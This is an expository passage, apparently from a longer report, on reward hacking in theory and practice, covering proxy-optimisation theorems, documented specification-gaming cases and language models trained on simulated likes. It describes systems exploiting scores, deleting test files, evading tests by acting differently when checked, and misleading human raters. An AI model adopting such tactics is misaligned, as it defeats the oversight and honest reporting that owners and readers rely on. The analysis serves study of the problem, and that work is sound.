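Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any proxy is safe to optimise whatever method the optimiser uses. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of situations and earns a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a stochastic one may choose at random with fixed probabilities. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions, with later rewards discounted.

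Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The proxy may still rate two policies as equal when one has a higher true reward.

Suppose a site chooses between three articles. Article A has a value of 10 to readers and gets 10 clicks, B has a value of 5 and also gets 10 clicks, and C has no value and gets no clicks. If the site must publish the same article every day, clicks are an unhackable proxy for value, because although A and B tie, no article gets more clicks than a better one. If the site can instead choose at random each day, the proxy becomes hackable. A policy that publishes A on 60 per cent of days and C on the rest averages 6 clicks and a value of 6. Switching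 from that policy to publishing B every day raises clicks to 10 but lowers value to 5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant (every policy earns the same) or they are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order). The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the formal result includes both. Neither case helps the owner much, because a constant proxy gives no guidance and an equivalent one already contains the owner's complete ranking.

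The proof relies on expected reward being linear, so a policy that mixes two others earns a weighted average of what they earn. If a proxy gives the same score to two policies that differ in true value, as clicks did with A and B, one can usually mix in a third policy so that the proxy ranks the worse option higher. The proof still holds if one considers only policies that come close to the best score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain enough mixtures.

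Restricting the policies more severely does help. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The deterministic policies form such a set. A safe proxy therefore exists, but the click count may not be it. In the first section's invented table of four options, clicks are hackable even without random choices, because the fabricated story gets more clicks than the accurate one but has less value.

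A proxy can also be hackable without an optimiser ever hacking it. The definition requires only one pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, and an optimiser might never come across them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward. One example in the paper is a dish-washing agent that happens to solve climate change, though an agent in training is very unlikely to find this behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

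Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary usage. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For a news site, the base policy could be the work of its human editors, and the software would be hacking the click count only if it left readers worse off than the editors did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and proves, under its own assumptions, that the reward functions it repairs are not hackable in this sense. Software optimising a proxy that is hackable in the stricter sense can therefore still serve readers better than the editors did.

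### Stopping the optimiser early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of situations, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They blended each pair in different proportions to create proxies that were closer to or further from the true reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing force. The true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem, most of these proxies were hackable, so hackability was far more common than a drop in the true reward. The percentage would be different for another selection of environments, and nobody knows which selection resembles a news site.

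Karwowski and colleagues also explain the drop geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and every reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, and the optimiser starts inside the solid, following the proxy at first raises both. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to change direction and move along that face, which may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each new face it reaches.

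The worked case with square roots needed diminishing returns to make true utility fall, but this explanation does not. Suppose that each unit of accuracy or appeal always adds 1 to true utility. While the site has idle resources, true utility rises linearly, because each extra unit of appeal adds 1. Once the site reaches a limit where each extra unit of appeal requires giving up two units of accuracy, true utility falls linearly, because each step adds 1 and subtracts 2.

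The geometry suggests a rule for when to stop optimising. The owner first needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which limits how wrong the proxy could be. At each step, the optimiser divides the gain in the proxy by the distance the policy has moved, and it stops when this ratio drops below sin θ times the steepest rate at which the proxy can rise. With a bound of 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5, it stops when the proxy is rising at less than half the steepest rate. For the website, this would be the point where the software has to change a lot of what it publishes to get a few more clicks. Most of that change would be to aspects of the content that clicks do not measure, some of which may matter to readers.

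If the bound is correct, this rule provably prevents the drop, and it did so in every experiment. However, it stops as soon as any true reward within the bound could begin to fall, even though the actual one might have kept rising. In the experiments, this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the bound is too small, the rule no longer protects against the drop, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping at all. An owner who never thought of accuracy might well set the bound too small, believing that clicks were nearly the whole objective.

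A cruder rule may still be useful. In the table, true utility is above its starting level until accuracy has fallen to about 0.006 units. An owner who stopped the software at almost any point before that would leave readers better off than at the start, though not as well off as at the peak. Neth proposes a rule that doesn't require knowing the angle. The owner stops the software when things seem to be getting worse, tries to construct a better proxy, and starts again. He acknowledges that the effects may be delayed and may have other causes. For example, a news site's readership might fall two years after the loss of accuracy that caused it, or it might fall because a rival site opened.

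### Updating the proxy as the system runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two changes to their model that prevent the loss. In one, the optimiser must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else changes. If a site has 8 units of accuracy and 1 of appeal, the optimiser can raise appeal only to 2, where the budget runs out. True utility rises from 3.83 to 4.24, but reaching the maximum possible 4.47 would require giving up some accuracy.

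It is difficult to make software preserve things nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention earlier proposals to penalise any large change to the state of the world, but expect this to remain hard to implement robustly.

The other change is to let the owner intervene at regular intervals, each time keeping the proxy, replacing it or switching the system off. This is not enough by itself, because a wasteful optimiser could greatly reduce accuracy for a negligible gain in appeal before the first check. An owner guarding against the worst case should then switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps raise the proxy.

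The owner also has to choose the right attributes each time. The sensitivity of an attribute is how much true utility rises per unit of the shared resource spent on it. In the worked case, the sensitivity is 1/(2√a) for accuracy and 1/(2√c) for appeal. At the start, with a = 5 and c = 1, these are 0.22 and 0.5, so appeal is the right proxy. At 5 units of each, the sensitivities are equal, and the owner should stop. If a site has more appeal than accuracy, accuracy is the right proxy.

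The general theorem is that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small efficient improvements in it also improve true utility. The owner can repeat such steps as long as the system does not change the world too much between checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies to guarantee that the process reaches the best possible state. The proxy contains both the most and the least sensitive attributes, so that resources move from where they matter least to where they matter most, and the optimiser holds everything else fixed.

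Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original problem. The proxy may need to include any attribute at some point, so the owner must be able to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to true utility. An owner who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The objection is strong against the guarantee of reaching the best state but weaker against updating in general, and Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. If an owner adds a rough accuracy check after a complaint, the new measure is still incomplete but omits less than the old one.

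In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies a different difficulty, which is how much communication a human and an AI system need to agree on what is good. In his model, the two start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of an objective are close, with high probability. For two parties and one task, he proves that on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough, where D is the number of possible states of the task, ε is the disagreement they will tolerate, and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

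The difficulty is that D grows so quickly. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe an article, there are 2³⁰ possible articles, or about a billion, and each further fact doubles the number. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, from which he concludes that agreement becomes impractical with an exponentially large number of tasks or agents. If these results carry over to practice, an owner cannot realistically settle every case with the software in advance, and has to decide which disagreements matter most. But his main theorem assumes perfectly rational parties who want to agree, so it concerns how hard it is to reach agreement, not how to supervise a system that games its measure.

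### When content creators respond to the measure

These models have a single optimiser, but on an open platform the people who produce the content also adapt to the measure. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between at least two creators, each of whom decides how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into one piece of content. A gaming trick is anything that raises engagement but makes the content worse for users, such as a misleading headline. Quality also raises engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform recommends the piece with the highest engagement score among those the user is willing to consume, and that piece's creator receives a prize worth 1.

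In one version, a piece with quality q and tricks g has an engagement score of q + g and costs the creator q + γg, where γ is the cost of tricks and lies between 0 and 1. It gives the user a utility of q − g/t + α, where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the utility of content made with no effort. Users don't consume a piece that would give them negative utility.

This last condition makes quality and tricks rise together. If t = 1 and α = 1, a creator can use 1 unit of tricks with no quality, which leaves the user's utility at exactly zero. To beat a rival on engagement, the creator adds more tricks, but must also add quality or the user will leave. Content with 2 units of tricks needs 1 unit of quality, and content with 3 needs 2. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and tricks take effort, content with more tricks never has less quality at equilibrium,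 where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. They also find a weak positive correlation between tricks and quality in a Twitter dataset.

Accuracy and appeal compete in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the site has fixed resources, so putting more into one leaves less for the other. The creators here choose how much to put in, and one who wants to win puts more into both quality and tricks, so the two rise together.

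Users don't necessarily benefit from the extra quality. When tricks are free, all users are alike and α is positive, creators add tricks until the user's utility is zero. If the platform instead recommended content at random from everything users would accept, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, so users would see plain content and receive a utility of α, which is 1 in the example. Immorlica and colleagues prove that with identical users and a positive α, engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendation, even if tricks cost something. If α is zero or negative, users get zero utility under both systems. When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, the researchers construct some cases where engagement ranking is better for users and others where it is worse.

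Making tricks take more effort can also lower quality. A creator will put in effort worth at most 1, the value of the prize. With t = 1, α = 1 and tricks that take no effort, a creator who puts in this much can produce 1 unit of quality and 2 units of tricks. If tricks take half as much effort as quality, the same total effort produces only a third of a unit of quality and 1⅓ units of tricks, because the creator still needs tricks to compete. Average quality falls along with the amount of trickery. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. This conflicts with the usual advice to keep a formula secret from click farms, which their model leaves out because every creator must satisfy a real user.

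Ranking content by engagement can even produce less total engagement than ranking it by quality. This happens when users have many different levels of tolerance, because each creator then targets one small group, expects few recommendations and invests little in quality. When users are identical, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

Immorlica and colleagues assume that users know how good content is for them before they consume it, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption is reasonable for insults and shouting, which readers notice at once, but for misinformation it is the most questionable one. Quality and tricks rise together in the model because creators have to compensate users for the tricks. A reader who believes a false story has no reason to leave, so its creator doesn't need to compensate with quality, and false stories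 could get worse without losing their audience.

### What the theorems assume about real optimisers

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimiser eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. Real software tests a limited number of headlines for a limited time, and its owner stops paying for the search when the extra clicks are worth less than the computing. As Neth points out, results of this kind describe the long run and don't show how quickly it arrives. In the table, the site still serves readers better than at the start when optimisation is nearly finished, but worse once it is finished.

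Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path an optimiser takes, so an unhackable proxy would be safe with any optimiser, including a badly designed one. For the same reason, their negative result shows only that some harmful step exists, not how likely a particular system is to take it. Karwowski and colleagues are more specific, and expect most training methods to follow roughly the steepest path. But their stopping rule requires knowing how often a policy takes each action in each situation. They say that estimating this in large environments may be resource-intensive and noisy, and a language model that writes articles can produce far more texts than anyone could list.

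The models also assume that the optimiser can reach the harmful states. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the lower bound on accuracy is high for a system that only ranks an honest newspaper's archive, and much lower for one that writes its own stories.

Theorems are most useful against general arguments that a proxy must be safe. The worked case refutes the argument that a system that maximises appeal must be good for readers overall because they value appealing stories. The example with three articles refutes the argument that a measure is safe to optimise if it never ranks a worse article above a better one, provided the site can mix the articles. No theorem here can establish that a particular language model, trained on the reactions of a particular audience, would go far enough to start inventing stories. Finding that out requires training the model and reading what it writes.

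## The catalogue of documented cases

Programmers recorded specification gaming decades before language models could write news stories. Most of the programs that did it controlled simulated bodies or played games. The best-known cases are gathered in two public collections.

### Krakovna's list and the digital evolution anecdotes

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published her list in April 2018 as a spreadsheet of 30 examples. She took them from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, put them into a common format, and added a form through which anyone could submit more. She decides whether a submission counts as specification gaming or is only a surprising solution. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet that a third party saved in April 2024, has 62 entries,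 only one of which is dated after 2019, so the list seems to have grown very little since 2020.

The other collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), is about evolutionary algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate designs, score each one with a formula called a fitness function, and produce the next generation by copying the best designs with random changes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers on specialist mailing lists for stories of such programs surprising them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

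About half of the anecdotes are about legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, or parallels with biology. The rest are about fitness functions that failed to capture the goal, or bugs that the evolving designs exploited. Of the 62 entries in the spreadsheet, 14 come from Lehman and colleagues' paper.

### Measures that leave out part of the goal

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race boats around a course. OpenAI trained a program to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The goal was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The reward was the game's score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the route but not when it makes progress around the course.

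OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in a racing game that circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. It could not have scored as much by completing the course in the normal way.

OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Human results would probably have supported this, because people mostly try to finish the race and hit targets on the way. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report a fix, but suggests letting the program imitate human players, adding a small amount of human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the program learns that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI warns that training on other games could go wrong, for example if the program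 learned from them that driving off the road hardly matters.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps towards a goal. In OpenAI's account, the points were part of the game's own scoring, and nobody added them to help the program learn. But the same thing can happen with rewards that researchers do add. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles. According to the spreadsheet, it circled the goal, but the experimenters wrote that it circled its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

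Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half, so it earns about 60 points per lap. If it also lost 1 point for each metre it moved away, it would earn nothing over a full lap.

Krakovna and colleagues note that a shaping reward can change which behaviour scores highest unless it is "potential-based". This means that the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

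γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is a number assigned to each situation, such as closeness to the goal, and γ is the factor by which the program discounts later rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), any loop ends at the same Φ where it began, so its rewards add up to zero.

The Lego case also began with a shaping reward. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, assuming that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. In one version, the program calculated this reward from the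 wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned it by flipping the brick over.

According to Krakovna and colleagues, the wrong point was the brick's underside, which faces upwards after a flip. In the original paper, the height of this point was the reward for grasping, not for the whole task as their retelling suggests. The paper mentions the flip in part of one sentence, in a list of mistakes the researchers made while designing the rewards. The same list includes an arm that never stacked the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

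Popov and colleagues found a combination of rewards that worked. They also eliminated the need for intermediate rewards by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper. The arm then came across finished stacks often enough to learn from a reward for stacking alone. Their trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

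### Loopholes in the environment

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like movements. The fitness function measured a creature's average speed along the ground over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. This worked because a tall body began with stored energy that it could turn into speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the fix was to let each creature use up this energy before the program started to reward movement.

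In a common retelling, the creatures had to reach a target, and the fix was to make taller ones start further away. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, mention neither the target nor the fix. The retelling better fits a 2018 experiment in the spreadsheet, in which an agent that could change its own body developed extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward.

Sims's creatures also exploited errors in the simulated physics. His program calculated motion with a simple approximation that became inaccurate at high speeds, so creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts shot through the water unrealistically fast. Others knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault that threw them into the air. After Sims corrected these errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

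The table below gives four more cases from Lehman and colleagues.

| Intended goal | Measure | What the system did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which objects are poisonous | Reward or punishment for each object eaten | Alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always alternated | The researchers put the objects in random order |
| Brake a landing aircraft smoothly | Low simulated stress on aircraft and pilot | Applied a force so large that the computer recorded it as zero | The researcher traced the fault to the force calculation |
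| Find a new low-energy structure of carbon | Energy according to a physics model | Put all the atoms at the same point | The physicists corrected the model, and the search found another flaw |
| Infer the rock layers underground | A standard geological score for how echoes line up | Produced chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert rejected the results |

### Interference with the measure

In these cases the measure itself stayed intact. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, interfered with it. Lenat wanted the program to invent useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it scored each one for its contribution to valuable discoveries. One heuristic discovered nothing but received the highest possible score by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. In response, the programmers moved part of the code to a section that the heuristics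 could not modify.

This spreadsheet entry lists Eurisko as a game-playing agent, but the self-crediting heuristic came from Eurisko's general search for heuristics, not from the fleet-design competition it won two years in a row by exploiting the rules.

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs. Its users write a set of tests, and its fitness function counts how many a candidate program passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. This exploited a gap in the tests, but in another experiment GenProg damaged the measure itself. The fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they still didn't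 work.

Lehman and colleagues report that one GenProg candidate deleted the files when it ran, whereas short summaries say that GenProg learned to delete them. Because of how the researchers had written the test, missing files gave every candidate a perfect score, so the others benefited without tampering with anything. If several systems competed on a website's click count and one of them corrupted the log, the owner likewise could not tell from the scores which one had done it.

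In a third GenProg experiment, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use. Some candidates then slept forever, using no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs in all these experiments.

### The gripper between the camera and the object

Human judgement can replace a written formula, but then the system's score depends on what the humans see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People took three to five seconds on average to respond. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model for the program.

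The reward model assigns a number to each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the two clips' totals are equal, the predicted chance that a person chooses clip 1 is 50 per cent. If clip 1's total is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. The reward is therefore high for whatever people tend to choose on screen.

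OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot was meant to grip the object firmly, but its performance was measured by the predicted preference of people who saw the scene from one angle.

The case shows that people formed a false impression and that this raised the robot's score. It is not evidence that the robot intended to deceive anyone, although OpenAI describes such behaviour as tricking the evaluators and the spreadsheet uses the word "pretends" for the robot's grasping. The training method doesn't require the robot to represent an observer. A program that tries out many positions and repeats those with high predicted rewards would end up with its gripper in front of the camera anyway.

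More feedback can correct some of these errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting human choices throughout training prevented the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In the game Pong, for example, the spreadsheet records a program that exploited a flaw in its reward model by bouncing the ball back and forth. A person who watched this could choose other clips, and the reward model would learn from the correction. The gripper error is harder to correct because the people judging the clips were themselves mistaken. Judging more clips from the same angle would have reinforced the error. They needed better information, such as the view from a second camera.

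### Organisms that "played dead"

In an experiment published in 2001, Charles Ofria and others studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. Ofria wanted to know how the organisms adapt to frequent mutations. To isolate this effect, he tried to stop them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

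Replication rates stayed level at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared harmless in the test and replicated quickly elsewhere. Any mutant that happened to stop on those inputs escaped deletion and its descendants multiplied, so the behaviour could evolve without the organisms understanding that they were in a test.

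Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and about half of those that passed would replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because it did not depend on a separate test.

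The specification in this case was Ofria's rule for deleting mutants, not a fitness function, and the intended outcome was a constant replication rate. The case is relevant to any owner who audits a system under conditions different from normal operation. If a website's software were trained partly on its audit results, and audits always used the same sample topics, its accuracy on those topics might be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest of the site.

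### The cases closest to the website

The gripper case is the closest to the website example, because the robot scored well by giving human observers a false impression. However, the robot earned a high reward only if people believed it was grasping the object, whereas a headline can earn a click from someone who doesn't believe the story. The gripper case is therefore even closer to that of a language model whose articles are rated for accuracy by people who cannot check the facts.

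The boat's score in CoastRunners, like the website's click count, was a plausible measure of success until a program searched for the highest total. Unlike the website, the boat had no audience to mislead, though the score might have misled a developer who looked at nothing else.

Lehman and colleagues also describe robots that evolved to send false signals. The small robots had blue lights and were rewarded for finding food and avoiding poison. After some robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine their blue lights at the poison. Lehman and colleagues class this as an unexpected but valid solution. It is probably not specification gaming, since the experimenters were studying how communication evolves, but it shows that selection for a score can produce false messages without language or any instruction to deceive. The deceptive robots benefited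 because others had evolved to follow the signal, much as a fabricated news story benefits from readers' trust in accurate ones.

None of the 62 entries in the spreadsheet describes a system that publishes claims to readers. Only one concerns a language model, which produced obscene text because a programming error had reversed the sign of its reward. The catalogue therefore can't show whether falsehoods attract more clicks or whether a system trained on clicks would write them.

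### Existence without a rate

Specification gaming occurs across several techniques. The entries in the spreadsheet date from 1983 to 2021 and include evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, learned reward models and Eurisko's search for heuristics. Some of the programs were very simple, so a system can game a specification without being highly intelligent or understanding its designers.

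The cases do not show how often gaming happens, because nobody has counted the projects in which it did not occur. The dates also reflect how people compiled the list. Of the 62 entries, 32 date from 2017 to 2019, ten from before 2000 and none from 2020. Researchers probably submitted recent examples while the list was new and attracting attention. Reinforcement learning was also growing quickly at the time, which would have produced more cases.

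Collections of documented cases have two opposing biases, and nobody knows which is larger. Collectors prefer striking stories, and Lehman and colleagues call their own selection a "greatest hits" collection. A reader of 32 such stories could easily conclude that evolutionary algorithms usually go wrong. But many cases never reach a journal. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and that researchers tend to regard gaming as a nuisance that distracts from their research question.

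Lehman and colleagues believe that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. Their opinion is informed, but they had asked for surprising stories. They suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience such surprises, but it would rely on self-reports and would not reveal how often a given experiment fails. Published accounts seldom include this information either. One exception is Peter Krcah's experiment in evolving creatures to jump. Most of the creatures evidently did jump, about 7 centimetres off the ground, and the program only "occasionally" produced one that cheated.

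The quality of the evidence also varies. Many entries in the spreadsheet cite research papers, but one cites a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back, and another cites a comment on an internet forum. The entry on overpowered weapons in the game *Elite Dangerous* quotes an explanation that they resulted from a networking problem. In another entry, a program makes a key reappear in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a note that this may be an intended feature. Removing such entries would not change the conclusion that specification gaming occurs, because the cases from Sims, GenProg and OpenAI have first-hand accounts, but the uneven evidence is a reason not to treat the number 62 as a measurement.

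### Are these just ordinary bugs?

A sceptic could reply that software has always contained bugs, and that programmers fix them when they find them. Many of the cases support this view. Eventually, Ofria's organisms stopped evading his rule, GenProg repaired its programs, and Popov and colleagues' arm learned to stack bricks. Some fixes took little more than shuffling a list. Gaming can even be useful. The aircraft case helped inspire a branch of software engineering that uses search algorithms to find faults.

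Krakovna has found that people who hear about a single case often say you can just close the loophole, but that this position is harder to maintain after 50 cases. Although each loophole looks obvious in hindsight, 50 different ones do not, which is a good reason not to expect designers to foresee them all. It is a weaker reason not to fix them one at a time, since programmers did close many of the loopholes on the list.

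A stronger reply is that every repair came after someone noticed the failure, and the scores often didn't reveal it. Krcah first scored his jumping creatures by the highest point their centre of gravity reached, and some turned into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures now got his best scores and appeared to jump almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that each was a long pole with heavy blocks on top, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. The researchers looking for underground rock layers were also delighted with their scores until an expert saw the layouts.

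Krcah's experience also shows that a repair can open a new loophole. The same thing happened to Ofria and to the physicists studying carbon, who ended the collaboration after the second flaw. Even an automatic guard may not be enough. In the video game *Road Runner*, a program got its character killed near the end of the first level to repeat the level for points. Researchers trained a neural network on human examples to block such moves, but the program found a corner of the screen where the network often failed to block them.

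A bug that is rare and hardly matters in ordinary use can become an optimiser's normal way of working. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, an evolutionary algorithm found a sequence of moves after which the game got stuck between levels and kept awarding points. This raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, and according to Lehman and colleagues, even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. It had done no harm because no human player had a reason to repeat that exact sequence.

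Some of the cases involve no bug. The CoastRunners software awarded points as its designers had intended, but OpenAI made a false assumption about what the points meant. Krakovna and colleagues trace even the exploits of simulator bugs to false assumptions of this kind. A website owner can make the same mistake about click counts even if the server logs every click correctly.

People can therefore repair most individual failures, as the objection says, but the repairs were easy partly because the experiments took little effort to repeat. When Sims's creatures fell over, he could change the program and start again, and nobody had been harmed. A news site's readers would already have seen the false stories by the time the owner found out. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to regularly check what their systems do, not only their scores. Krcah could do this by watching a short video of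 a creature. The owner of a news site would have to read the articles and check their facts, which is the work the click count was supposed to save.

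## Experiments that optimise language models for audience response

Several experiments with language models resemble the website-clicks example more closely than the catalogued cases do. Researchers reward a model for text that an audience prefers, then check what else about the text has changed. In most of these experiments, a second language model serves as the audience.

### Posts written for simulated likes

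In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran the closest test of the website example. They had two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), write social media posts about news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They used 1,024 articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing. They told each model to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

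GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 characters. For each training article, the writing model produced two posts, and each character commented on both and chose one to like. El and Zou then trained the writing model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular post and trained the model to produce the more popular one. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments, because comments, unlike votes, can show which part of a post appealed to them.

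Afterwards, the trained and untrained versions wrote posts about the same unseen articles and competed for likes. The excess win rate is how far the trained version's win rate exceeds 50 per cent, the rate for a tie. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the posts for disinformation.

| Version | Excess win rate (points) | Posts flagged as disinformation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | – |
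| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 3.97% | +139.2% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | – |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen trained with text feedback. Flagged posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. The percentage increase is large because the untrained model rarely made such errors. About 95 per cent of the trained model's posts still passed the check.

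El and Zou ran the same experiment with sales pitches and election campaign statements. Every measure of harm in both tasks rose for both models under both training methods, mostly by small amounts. With text feedback, for example, the share of campaign statements with invented figures rose from 5.70 to 7.23 per cent for Qwen and from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent for Llama.

The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain followed rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception followed text feedback. The election figures also combine results from different models, while the social media figures come from a single trained model.

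### What the check counted

To check for disinformation, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether a post introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that were not in the prompt. One article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. A post by a model trained with text feedback said 80, and this counted as disinformation. El and Zou reasonably argue that small errors matter in crisis reporting, but "at least 78" does not rule out 80.

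The check is therefore itself a proxy for misinformation. It does not detect invented quotations, false accusations or misleading headlines, which a website that maximises clicks might use more often than wrong numbers. It would also flag a correct figure that the model remembered from another source. The 4.79 per cent figure measures unsupported numbers, and the rate of misinformation could be higher or lower.

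El and Zou compared the check with human labels on 20 posts. The two agreed on 18, and the check wrongly flagged one post and missed another. Twenty posts are too few to estimate how many cases the check misses. If 3% of the posts that passed contained an invented number, the check would have missed about 30 posts from the untrained Qwen, more than the 17 it found.

### The model that invented fewer numbers

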